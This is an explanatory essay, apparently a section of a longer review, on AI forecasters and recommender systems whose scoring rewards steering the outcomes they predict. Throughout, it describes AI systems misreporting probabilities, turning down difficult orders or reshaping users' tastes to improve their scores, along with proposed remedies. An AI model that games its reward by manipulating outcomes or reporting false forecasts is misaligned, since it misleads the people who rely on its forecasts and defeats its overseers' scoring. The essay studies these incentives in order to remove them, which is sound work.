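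Corrective information can make a forecast's effect fade. A new teacher sees the child's work and a listener hears the song, so neither has to rely on an old forecast. This helps more when the evidence is clear. The best songs recovered from the false ranking, but most did not, perhaps because listeners had no strong preference among them. A forecast about the distant future may go uncorrected for longer, since nobody can check it against the outcome until much of the time has passed.

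These explanations come mainly from comparing studies that differ in many other ways, and no researcher has varied all of these conditions in a single experiment. The studies also measure different outcomes, such as a test score, a degree or a recession, so comparing them can't show that influence rises with the horizon. The school studies that measured the same outcome in successive years found the largest effect in the first year.

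## AI systems scored on distant outcomes

Developers now train language models to forecast elections, prices and diplomatic events, and they usually grade the forecasts with some version of the Brier score. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) expect these forecasts to influence society more as the models approach the accuracy of superforecasters, the best human forecasters. They give the example of an AI system whose recession forecast discourages investors.

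### How the reward could grow with the horizon

Suppose an AI system publishes the chance that a country will be in recession h months later. The honest forecast is 30% at every horizon, and a gloomier forecast makes firms invest less. Half of the effect on the economy arrives in the first year, and half of what remains arrives in each later year. Let the response slope be

0.4(1 − 2^(−h/12)).

These numbers are assumptions. The table shows the report with the best expected Brier score, the real chance of a recession after that report, and how much lower its expected loss is than the honest forecaster's 0.21.

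| Horizon (months) | Response slope | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 29.5% | 30.0% | 0.00002 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 28.5% | 29.9% | 0.0002 |
| 12 | 0.200 | 23.3% | 28.7% | 0.0027 |
| 36 | 0.350 | 6.7% | 21.8% | 0.0163 |
| 60 | 0.388 | 0% | 18.4% | 0.0263 |

At a one-month horizon, the system gains almost nothing by misreporting. At three years, it scores best by announcing a 6.7% chance of a recession when the real chance is 21.8%. At four years or more, it scores best by ruling out a recession.

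When the forecast horizon lengthens from one month to three years, the slope rises about 16-fold and the gain about 770-fold. The gain grows faster because a steeper slope increases the gain from each point of misreporting and also makes larger misreports worthwhile.

Falsely reassuring forecasts prevent some recessions here, but as with the weaker bank, the effect reverses when the honest forecast is higher. If the honest forecast were 70%, then with the same slope at three years, a forecast of 93.3% would score best and would raise the chance of a recession to 78.2%.

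The pattern depends on the assumption that the effect builds up. If the slope instead started at 0.2 and halved every year, it would be only 0.025 after three years. The best report would then be 29.5%, the same as the one-month report in the table.

### The argument for concern

Abram Demski told an early version of this worry as a short story, *The Parable of the Predict-O-Matic* (2019), about a machine that is supposed only to predict accurately but ends up interfering with the world. With the horizon added, the argument has four premises:

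1. Outcomes further in the future respond more strongly to a published forecast.
2. The score rewards a system for exploiting that response.
3. Training produces a system that pursues its score, even by steering.
4. The system can predict how people will respond to its answers.

If all four are true, a developer who lengthens the forecast horizon should expect more steering. Each of them is open to objection, though.

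Forecasts don't always affect distant outcomes more than near ones. Teachers' expectations in North Carolina had no measurable effect on test scores a year later, although expectations in another study seem to have affected who completed a degree. An AI system's forecast might have a lasting effect because people can consult it every day, but the system would presumably also update it as news arrived. If it revised a three-year forecast every week, each version would have only a week to influence people, so a large effect would require many successive forecasts to push them in the same direction.

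The reward for steering outcomes may also be too small to matter. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, lowered a model's Brier score from 0.221 to 0.147 by training it and organising its research better. That 0.074 improvement is nearly 30 times the gain from steering at 12 months in the recession example. Many questions also concern outcomes that a forecast can't steer. About half of the Polymarket questions in ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, were about sports, according to a table in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025). If the outcomes of only one question in ten responded to forecasts as the economy does in the example, the average gain at 12 months would be about 0.0003.

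This objection is weaker at long horizons and for very good forecasters. At a three-year horizon, the gain from steering is about a fifth of the improvement that Chai and colleagues achieved. Once a system has used nearly all the available evidence, it can't improve its score much by forecasting better, so steering would account for more of any further gain.

### What different training methods reward

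Whether a system learns to raise its score by influencing the outcomes it predicts depends on how developers train it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) say that an incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the score, and *hidden* if the system wouldn't learn it even with unlimited training. They warn that a small change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the scoring method stays the same.

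Training on fixed data does not expose a model to the incentive to steer outcomes, because its forecasts cannot change outcomes that are already recorded. Suppose recessions followed in 30% of past cases like the current one. Forecasts of 25% and 35% each have an expected squared-error loss of 0.2125, compared with 0.2100 for a forecast of 30%, so training moves both towards 30%.

Suppose developers publish the model's forecasts in many similar countries, wait for the outcomes, and reinforce whichever forecasts scored better. With the 12-month slope of 0.2, a forecast of 25% has an expected loss of 0.2075 and one of 35% has an expected loss of 0.2155, so training pushes the forecasts below 30%. This can happen even if the developers didn't intend it and the model doesn't understand why lower forecasts score better.

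Some methods of training on live outcomes don't reward steering. Ordinary retraining takes the latest outcomes as given, so if it settles, it settles on a stable model rather than the best-scoring one. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which developers often use to train forecasters, should also give little reward for steering. It draws several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose developers published one of these answers and graded the whole group against the outcome that followed. A more predictable outcome would improve every answer's expected score by the same amount, so comparing answers with the group's average would cancel most of the reward for steering.

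Selecting whole models by their live results can reward steering if each model has its own outcomes. Krueger and colleagues studied this with *population-based training*, which trains many copies of a model side by side and periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%.

In one test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the right prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. Models with ordinary training almost never exploited this. When the researchers added selection between copies of the model, models from large populations often exploited it, accepting a larger error now for a smaller one later.

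In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the agent to count only its immediate reward, so it should always defect. With ordinary training it nearly always did, but selection often produced agents that cooperated. Although the cooperation was harmless in itself, it shows that selection can make a system act on a longer horizon than the single step its designers set.

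Cooperation can also arise without selection. A simple learning method called Q-learning, also set to ignore later rewards, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The agent usually repeated its last move, so its cooperative moves mostly followed cooperation and its defections mostly followed defection, which made cooperation look more rewarding than it was.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which users become more interested in any topic the site shows them, and visit less if they dislike what they see. Selection among 20 recommenders made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, nearly all the remaining visitors were of a single type. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't find ways to gain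 accuracy by changing users. The researchers had built the changes in users into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can amplify them, not how large they are on real sites.

Developers who keep whichever forecaster has the best live record are also selecting on results. Paleka and colleagues point out that this can reward gambling. Suppose many questions about 2025 depend on a presidential election that looks like a coin toss. A forecaster that treats one candidate's victory as certain will do very well half the time and very badly the other half, so in a large field the winner will probably be one of the gamblers who guessed right. Long horizons make this worse, because a single election or pandemic can affect most of the outcomes. A developer might therefore select for overconfidence long before selecting for forecasters that steer the outcomes they predict.

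If competing models all forecast the same events, steering an outcome to make it more predictable gives none of them much advantage, because it helps the rivals too. Steering can give a model more of an advantage when each one serves its own region or group of users.

### Feedback and foresight at long range

A system could learn to influence outcomes through its forecasts by trial and error, which requires observing the outcomes, or it could work out in advance how people will respond. Both become harder as the forecast horizon lengthens.

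Long horizons help trial and error in one way, because the gain from steering is larger and so easier to detect. In the recession example, suppose a developer compares a model that reports honestly with one that gives the best-scoring reports. For the expected difference in their scores to be twice its standard error, each model needs more than 600 million independent outcomes at one month, about 52,000 at 12 months, and about 2,400 at 36 months.

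But outcomes at 36 months are slow to arrive. There are also only about 200 countries, and their outcomes would be far from independent, since countries often fall into recession together. Trial and error seems more plausible when there are many separate outcomes, such as whether each of a million students completes a degree.

A system with foresight wouldn't need to wait, but it would have to predict, for example, whether a gloomy forecast would cause a recession by frightening investors or prevent one by alarming the government. As before, uncertainty about the direction of the effect weakens the incentive to steer. If the system assigned 60% probability to a slope of 0.35 and 40% to a slope of −0.35, its best three-year report would be 28.4% instead of 6.7%.

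Some long-range responses to forecasts are easier to foresee. If a law requires extra funding for any district whose predicted population falls below a threshold, a system needs only the law and an estimate of what the money will do. Language models could also learn about responses from their training text, which describes how people reacted to past polls, market prices and warnings about banks. A model may therefore have learned a good deal about how forecasts affect people before it has published any.

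### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Because waiting for events to resolve is slow, researchers usually train AI forecasters on questions whose answers are already known. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write forecasting questions from about 248,000 news articles published between June 2023 and April 2025, and another to filter the questions and remove hints about the answers. This left 52,183 questions, each with a short answer that was usually a name or a place. They then trained OpenForecaster, a model with 8 billion parameters, to give an answer and a probability that the answer is right. They report that it matches much larger commercial models.

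In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions, with forecast horizons of 7 to 90 days. For each question, the model could search the web and read pages, with filters meant to block anything published after the forecast date. Its reward was one minus the Brier score.

Their training took 33 rounds of updates. If every round had waited for the outcomes of new 90-day forecasts, the training would have lasted about eight years. Developers could overlap the rounds, but the model would then learn from the results of forecasts made by much older versions of itself.

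Training on resolved questions also makes it hard to teach long-range forecasting. A question about whether something will happen before 2036 can have a known answer today only if an event has already settled it. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one widely used set of questions had resolved early like this, which lets a model guess the answer from the question's inclusion in the set. They add that sorting the training questions by date, so that a model never learns about later events first, teaches it to forecast only a short way ahead.

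In both projects, the outcomes were fixed before the model gave its answers, so training can't have rewarded those answers for changing them. This doesn't show how the models will behave once people act on their forecasts. Rubi and Johannes discuss this problem in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* for an oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. An oracle that learned to report its real estimates would give the same answers throughout training as one that learned to maximise its expected score. The two could differ afterwards, when a forecast can affect its outcome. For example, if forecasts of 80% and 30% would each be correct once published, an oracle that maximises its expected score chooses 80%, while one that only reports its estimates has no reason to prefer either.

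Rubi and Johannes think there is some reason to expect training to produce the honest version. Both versions have to estimate probabilities, but the score-maximising one also has to calculate which report will score best. On past questions that extra calculation never improves the result, so training may favour the simpler, honest version. This argument is plausible but not conclusive, because developers usually start from a general-purpose model that has already been through other kinds of training. If the model learned there to look for any way to raise its reward, it might do the same when it forecasts.

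Another open question is whether an oracle optimizes each forecast separately. One that optimized for its total accuracy over all future questions might give a poor answer now to bring about more easy questions later. Rubi and Johannes think that training may well produce a system that optimizes only for the current question, but they say developers can't yet guarantee or test this. Even that wouldn't be enough at a long horizon, because a system forecasting a single event in 2040 could still take into account fourteen years of its forecast's consequences.

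Harmful self-fulfilling forecasts may be less common than this suggests. If an oracle predicts that people will do something and regret it, they can choose not to do it, so a forecast that comes true will often describe something its readers accept. Rubi and Johannes note that this protection fails when each person gains by acting on the forecast but everyone loses when they all do, as when shareholders sell because they expect others to sell.

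Chai and colleagues train a forecaster without using outcomes. A language model that doesn't know what happened grades the forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning. They chose this method because outcomes arrive late and are a noisy measure of forecast quality. When they checked 150 attempts at 30 live questions, the attempts with faulty reasoning were right about as often as those without detected errors. Because the grade ignores the outcome, the forecaster can't raise it by steering the event, but it might still learn to produce reasoning that merely looks good to the grader.

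AI forecasters seem to be close to human crowds but not reliably better. In the summer of 2024, according to Lee and colleagues, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 on ForecastBench, while the median forecast of the general public scored 0.121 and a leading language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122. Chai and colleagues later compared newer systems on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved between August 31 and September 5, 2026. Their forecaster scored 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human benchmark and 0.205 for GPT-5.5. With so few questions, the gap between their forecaster and the human benchmark could be due to chance, and stronger models than the ones they tested were already available.

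The models did worse when Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from them. Their trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, both slightly worse than the 0.250 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. The crowd scored 0.189. When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215. Much of their apparent forecasting skill may therefore come from copying the market price, which Paleka and colleagues had warned about.

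An AI system that repeats a public market price probably adds little to the price's influence. AI systems could have more influence if they become clearly more accurate than the markets, or if people trust them more than their record justifies.

### Agents and recommendation systems

An AI agent can change an outcome it has forecast even if no one reads the forecast. Suppose an agent manages a company's deliveries and predicts that 95% of next quarter's orders will arrive on time. If the company scores this prediction at the end of the quarter, the agent can improve its score by turning down difficult orders. Rubi and Johannes point out that training on past questions can't distinguish a system that would do this from one that only tries to be accurate when it makes the forecast. During training, neither system can act on the outcome after making its forecast.

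Developers often want an agent to influence outcomes, so they object only to some of the ways it does this. The horizon affects which of those ways increase its reward. In reinforcement learning, developers set the horizon partly through a *discount factor*, which determines how much later rewards count. With a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts 37% as much as an immediate one, and with a factor of zero, only the immediate reward counts. But in experiments by Krueger and colleagues, some agents trained with a factor of zero still gave up immediate reward for later reward.

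Developers already optimise recommendation systems for long-run outcomes. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes one designed to keep users coming back. Retention is hard to optimise directly, so the system learns from signals that arrive sooner and in much larger numbers, including users' later interests and negative reactions. In live tests, it increased engagement and retention. Xia, Peng and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation*, combine a language model for high-level planning with reinforcement learning that adapts to each user. They report higher long-term satisfaction than earlier methods on real-world datasets.

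Engineers have good reason to lengthen the horizon, because a system optimized for immediate clicks can show people increasingly similar material until they get bored and leave. A longer horizon includes that loss in the score. But people may come back because the recommendations suit them better or because they have changed what people want, and a higher retention rate doesn't distinguish between the two. If a company tests several versions on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the best retention, it selects on live results much as the simulated news site did.

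*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes the problem. The standard model of an agent has a single reward function, which assigns a value to each step the agent takes. The paper instead uses a separate reward function for each set of preferences a person might have, and the agent's actions can change which set the person holds. The same step can then have a different value after the person's preferences change.

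Suppose a news app can show a user either careful reporting or outrage videos. At first, a month of reporting gives the user 0.6 units of satisfaction and a month of outrage gives 0.5. But the first month of outrage changes the user's taste, and each later month of outrage gives 0.9. If the app is scored on the user's satisfaction over one month, it does better with reporting. Over a year, reporting gives 12 × 0.6 = 7.2 units and outrage gives 0.5 + 11 × 0.9 = 10.4, so the app does better by changing the user's taste. By the user's original taste, the year of outrage is worth only 12 × 0.5 = 6 units.

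Judging the app by the user's original taste would remove this reward for cultivating outrage. It would also penalize changes the user would later be glad of, such as coming to enjoy opera. The paper compares eight ways to define what such a system should aim for and concludes that each may allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Krueger and colleagues would often prefer a system with no incentive to change or preserve people's preferences, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

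## Ways to remove the incentive, and how they fare at long horizons

Training only on questions that have already resolved doesn't reward a forecaster for steering outcomes, but it teaches the forecaster little about the distant future. Exponential scoring rules keep misreports small, but the designer has to know how sharply the outcome's probability can change with the forecast, which is hard when the outcome is decades away. Other remedies change what the forecaster predicts or how its score depends on the outcome, and each has different problems at long horizons.

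### Forecasting each possible response

A conditional forecast predicts what would happen under each action people might take. The pair of outbreak probabilities in the epidemic example is a forecast of this kind, and both probabilities can be correct whichever action the officials choose.

Boeken and colleagues proved that if we know only which factors affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the conditions block every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. If the forecast also frightens people into staying at home, whatever the officials decide, the chance of an outbreak without distancing still depends on the published number. A less obvious problem arises if the officials also see a confidential hospital report. If they impose distancing despite a reassuring forecast, the report was probably alarming, so the risk of an outbreak with distancing is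 higher after a reassuring forecast than after a gloomy one.

Even then, the correct forecast may not score best. In an example they adapt from Othman and Sandholm, a decision-maker chooses between two options, such as two products a company might launch. Product A has a 50% chance of success and product B has 25%, and the company will launch whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster gets A launched and has an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A forecaster who forecasts B correctly but claims that A has only a 20% chance gets B launched and has a lower expected loss of 0.19, because B's result is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never tested because A isn't launched.

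One way to remove the incentive is to pay the forecaster according to how well the company does. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the honest forecaster expects to earn 0.5 and the dishonest one 0.25. This payment alone doesn't reward accuracy, since a forecast of 90% for A would lead to the same launch. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a proper score for the launched product, scaled down so it can never outweigh the difference in value between the products. If the company adds 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), the honest forecaster expects 0.65 and the dishonest one 0.41.

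The company must know the smallest difference between its options and assign a value to every outcome. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, warns that values are often hard to specify and that some outcomes change what the decision-maker wants. Both problems seem worse for outcomes thirty years away. The forecaster also has a reason to bring about whatever the company values, so this repair redirects the incentive to influence outcomes instead of removing it.

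The other repair is to penalise only the forecast's inaccuracy. This leaves out the event's unpredictability, which is what makes steering pay. Suppose n similar cases receive the same forecast p and the same action, and the event happens in a share s of them. The penalty is

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

For example, if the forecast is 30% and the event happens in 40 of 100 cases, the penalty is 0.0076. Over many such groups, the average penalty equals the squared misreport. In the recession example, the expected penalty would be about 0.003 for the steering report of 23.3% and zero for the honest report of 30%.

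This works even if the forecast still influences the outcome, as long as a correct forecast exists. But it doesn't help choose between several correct forecasts. In the newspaper's bank-run example, forecasts of 10% and 90% would both have an expected penalty of zero. The method also needs at least two comparable outcomes for each action, and there will be only one global temperature in 2100.

A long horizon also multiplies the number of conditions. Ten successive yes-or-no decisions create 1,024 possible histories, and only one of them will happen. A forecaster could condition on just the first decision, but the forecast might then influence the other nine. Boeken and colleagues acknowledge that, even without this complication, the assumption that the conditions block all influence can be hard to justify.

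In another method, from Chen and colleagues, the decision-maker chooses partly at random and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of picking the chosen option. Every option then counts equally in the expected score, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. But if a coin toss settled each of ten decisions, the score for the one observed history would be multiplied by 1,024. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random.

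### Six months of pandemic scenarios

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub tested conditional forecasts. From December 2020, it brought together teams that projected cases, hospital admissions and deaths under shared assumptions. Each round had four scenarios, which usually combined two levels of two factors, such as high or low vaccine uptake and a more or less transmissible variant. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 public rounds with what happened.

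In seven of the rounds, an unanticipated new variant invalidated the scenarios' assumptions. These variants arrived an average of 22 weeks into a projection (median 16), while the first four rounds covered 26 weeks. The researchers excluded the weeks after these arrivals and the scenarios that matched reality less well, which left 31% of the projected weeks across all scenarios.

Even in those weeks, the teams' combined projections were too confident. Their 95% ranges contained the actual figure about 79% of the time, compared with only about 40% for a typical single model. The combined projections did 39% to 58% better than assuming no change, on a measure that penalises both misses and wide ranges. They did worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which used more recent data.

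These results show how hard it is to list the conditions that will matter in six months. After Omicron, the designers allowed for a hypothetical variant that could escape immunity, and no later variant overturned their assumptions. Broad conditions like this may last longer, but they are harder to check. The results don't show whether conditioning removes a forecast's influence, because the variants were not reactions to the projections.

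Even after the fact, it can be hard to know which scenario came true. For three rounds, Howerton and colleagues lacked the data to assess the assumptions about distancing and similar measures, which are among the most likely responses to an alarming projection.

The Hub handled the many possible futures by examining a few at a time. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, explain that combining many factors takes too long and produces results that are hard to interpret. After seeing a round of projections on booster vaccines, policymakers asked for another on whether to release them earlier. A series of short conditional forecasts needs fewer branches than one long forecast, but no one knows at the start how the series will end.

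Runge and colleagues add that assigning probabilities to a set of scenarios can turn it into an ordinary forecast. But if the scenarios include policy choices, their probabilities may depend on the forecast itself, which would make it performative again.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A developer can avoid listing people's responses by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls a system trained this way a *counterfactual oracle*. Most of the time, its developers give the oracle a reward of zero and switch it off before reading its answer. Occasionally, a random draw triggers an *erasure*, which hides the answer from everyone. An automated system stores the answer until the outcome is known, then rewards the oracle under a proper scoring rule. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody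 reads its answer.

They tested the idea by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of the original profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions remained wrong. For example, if a company would earn 6 without a published prediction, the network predicts 6, and publishing that prediction raises the profit to 7.8. The correct prediction to publish would be 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5.

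A counterfactual oracle is therefore better for warnings than for planning. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want the answers to be self-defeating. In the epidemic example, the oracle would predict an outbreak, and officials would prevent it. A hospital that used the same prediction to decide how many beds it needed would have far too many.

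Long horizons make the training very slow. Suppose users ask one ten-year question a week and the developers erase 1% of the answers. After a decade, the developers would have about five erased answers and almost certainly no scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke let one erasure cover many questions, which would produce more scores, but users would lose all those answers at once.

When an answer is erased, people also have to do without it until the outcome occurs. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle has to predict what happens after they read the second one's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking again. The wait is a minor inconvenience for a question about next week, but a government whose ten-year economic forecast was erased might have to go without an oracle's answer for a decade.

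The rule is even harder to follow when several developers have oracles. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that building one oracle would be evidence that others could exist. Suppose two oracles predict the profit of the company that would earn 6, and their developers erase answers independently. When one oracle's answer is hidden, investors usually still read the other's, so each oracle learns to predict 4.2 plus 60% of the other's prediction. Both end up predicting 10.5, which is also the correct public forecast. If several public forecasts could be correct, the oracles might settle on a harmful one, even though neither is rewarded for the effect of its own answers.

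The developers could prevent this by using a shared random draw to hide all the answers together, but every developer would have to take part. Rubi and Johannes also think the safety of counterfactual oracles depends on how the oracles interact. They add that the versions developers have some idea how to build are less safe than some that nobody yet knows how to build.

Some variants change the training. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, argues that a plain sequence predictor could replace the reward-seeking system. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, answers are erased only in the oracle's internal model of the world, so users don't lose any real answers. But the oracle then needs a good model of what would happen if nobody read its answers, and over a long horizon, checking that model would take years.

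Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting an oracle to a short list of safe answers. The oracle then can't write a manipulative message, but it can still make a self-fulfilling forecast. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the answer true.

### Making forecasters compete

When a forecaster makes an outcome more predictable, a rival who predicts the same outcome benefits too. Hudson uses this to remove the reward for steering. Two or more forecasters predict what would happen under each option, and each one's score is

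own score − average score of the others.

This *zero-sum* rule resembles the comparison with a group's average in GRPO.

Suppose two forecasters advise the company choosing between products A and B, and for each product the company believes the more favourable forecast. If both are honest, it launches A and each expects a score of zero. If both claim that A has a 20% chance, the company launches B, but each still expects zero. Either could then do better by telling the truth about A, because the company would launch A and the honest forecaster would expect to win by 0.09 under the Brier score. A forecaster who instead exaggerates B's chance to 80% gets B launched but expects to lose to an honest rival by 0.30.

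Hudson proved that at every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option and all the forecasters report its true probabilities. They can misreport the probabilities of rejected options, but a large enough error gives a rival a chance to win. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can guarantee both the best choice and accurate forecasts for it.

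The 1,024 histories are less of an obstacle here because the decision-maker can ask the forecasters to compare two halves of the possible plans, then keep the better half and repeat. Ten comparisons are enough to find the best plan, but the forecasters have to predict which plan the later comparisons will select.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training let models learn how their forecasts affected a simulated decision-maker's choice. With ordinary scoring, the models became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate about the actions overall, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Both kinds of accuracy improved with zero-sum scoring, and the decision-maker did better. Zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate. The results are encouraging, but the simulated outcomes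 arrived immediately and the set of actions was complete.

The steering rewards cancel at any horizon, because the forecasters all predict the same outcome. But the theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities, which is less plausible for distant events. Suppose two forecasters both know that product A has a 50% chance of success, but only one knows that product B has a 48% chance. The other thinks B's chance is 10%. The better-informed forecaster can claim 51% for B, get it launched and expect to outscore the other by about 0.14. The company ends up with the slightly worse product because the forecasters' knowledge differs most about B.

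Hudson acknowledges this limitation. In the experiments, small differences between forecasts from the same model did not lead to dishonesty, but two independent AI systems could disagree much more about an event in 2040.

Competition can also give a forecaster a new reason to interfere directly with the outcome. If one forecaster says 60% and the other says 40%, the first gains 0.2 points if the event happens and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. An AI agent in the first forecaster's position has a reason to make the event happen, and a long horizon gives it more time to do so.

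### Scoring against a later forecast

These remedies still depend on eventually seeing the outcome. An institution could instead score a ten-year forecast after one year, using whatever forecasters believe by then. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a platform that would collect predictions about the middle of the century and score them periodically in this way, while also using interim indicators. The scoring would resemble the daily settlement of gains and losses in futures markets. But the price of a futures contract has to match the actual market price when the contract expires. *Save 2050* acknowledges that a prediction about 2050 has no such anchor in the meantime, so noise and sentiment may dominate its price.

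*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that never needs to observe the outcome. After each forecast, the market may close at random. When it closes, it pays all but a few forecasters according to how well they predicted the final forecast. The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know more. The payment is the logarithmic score a forecaster would expect if the final forecast were the true probability. Under the paper's assumptions, this rewards honest reporting.

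But if later forecasters rely too heavily on earlier ones, the same payment can reward steering. Suppose their own evidence points to 30%, and they average that with a published forecast, so the later forecast has a response slope of 0.5. An early forecaster does best by publishing about 10%, which brings the later forecast down to about 20%. This changes opinion about the event but may not affect the event itself.

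Scoring by the squared difference between the earlier and later forecasts removes this reward. But if a ten-point misreport pulls the later forecast five points toward it, the gap is only five points, and the penalty is a quarter of what it would be if the later forecasters ignored the earlier forecast. If they copied it completely, any forecast would get a perfect score. AI forecasters might well copy it, since much of their apparent skill may already come from copying market prices.

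The early forecast can also affect the event itself. Suppose a gloomy six-year forecast for the secondary school persuades some parents to choose another school. A year later, a competent forecaster sees the smaller intake and lowers the forecast for the sixth year. The first forecaster is then rewarded for an effect that would otherwise take six years to appear in the score.

Scoring against a later forecast therefore shortens the wait without removing the influence. It could also make steering easier to learn, because slow feedback is one of the main obstacles to learning it by trial and error. Keeping the early forecast secret until it is scored would prevent both effects. This would work like a counterfactual oracle with one year of secrecy instead of ten, but the score would be only as reliable as the later forecasters' judgement.

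*Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling a market on the evidence that participants submit instead of on their beliefs. Other people can inspect the evidence, so the forecasters are not simply predicting one another. For a question about 2050, though, the evidence available next year may not do much to answer it.

### Checking forecasts for consistency

A developer can also check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) presents ten such checks. The simplest is that the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Another is that the chance of two events both happening should equal the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. The paper measures a violation by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the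 forecasts. For example, if a system gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins.

They compared these measures with the Brier scores of forecasters built on eight language models. For the check that multiplies probabilities, the correlation with the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles, so forecasters with fewer violations also tended to be more accurate. Other checks were much less informative about accuracy. The correlation for the simplest check was 0.60 on the platform questions but −0.36 on the news questions.

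Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which explains part of the correlation between the two. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or in accuracy. A system that answers 50% to every question would pass several checks. They therefore warn that a model trained to be consistent might learn to pass the checks without forecasting any better.

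Consistency checks give a result immediately at any horizon. The researchers created 3,000 of them from questions that resolve by or in 2028. But they measured the link between consistency and accuracy on questions that resolved within a few months in 2024, so they could only suggest that the link also holds over longer periods.

Consistency checks don't reward a forecaster for changing the outcome, because they don't use the outcome. For the same reason, they can't detect when a forecaster is steering the outcome. A forecaster that gives a 0% chance of a recession and a 100% chance of no recession is perfectly consistent, even if it chose those numbers because they would make a recession less likely and improve its Brier score.
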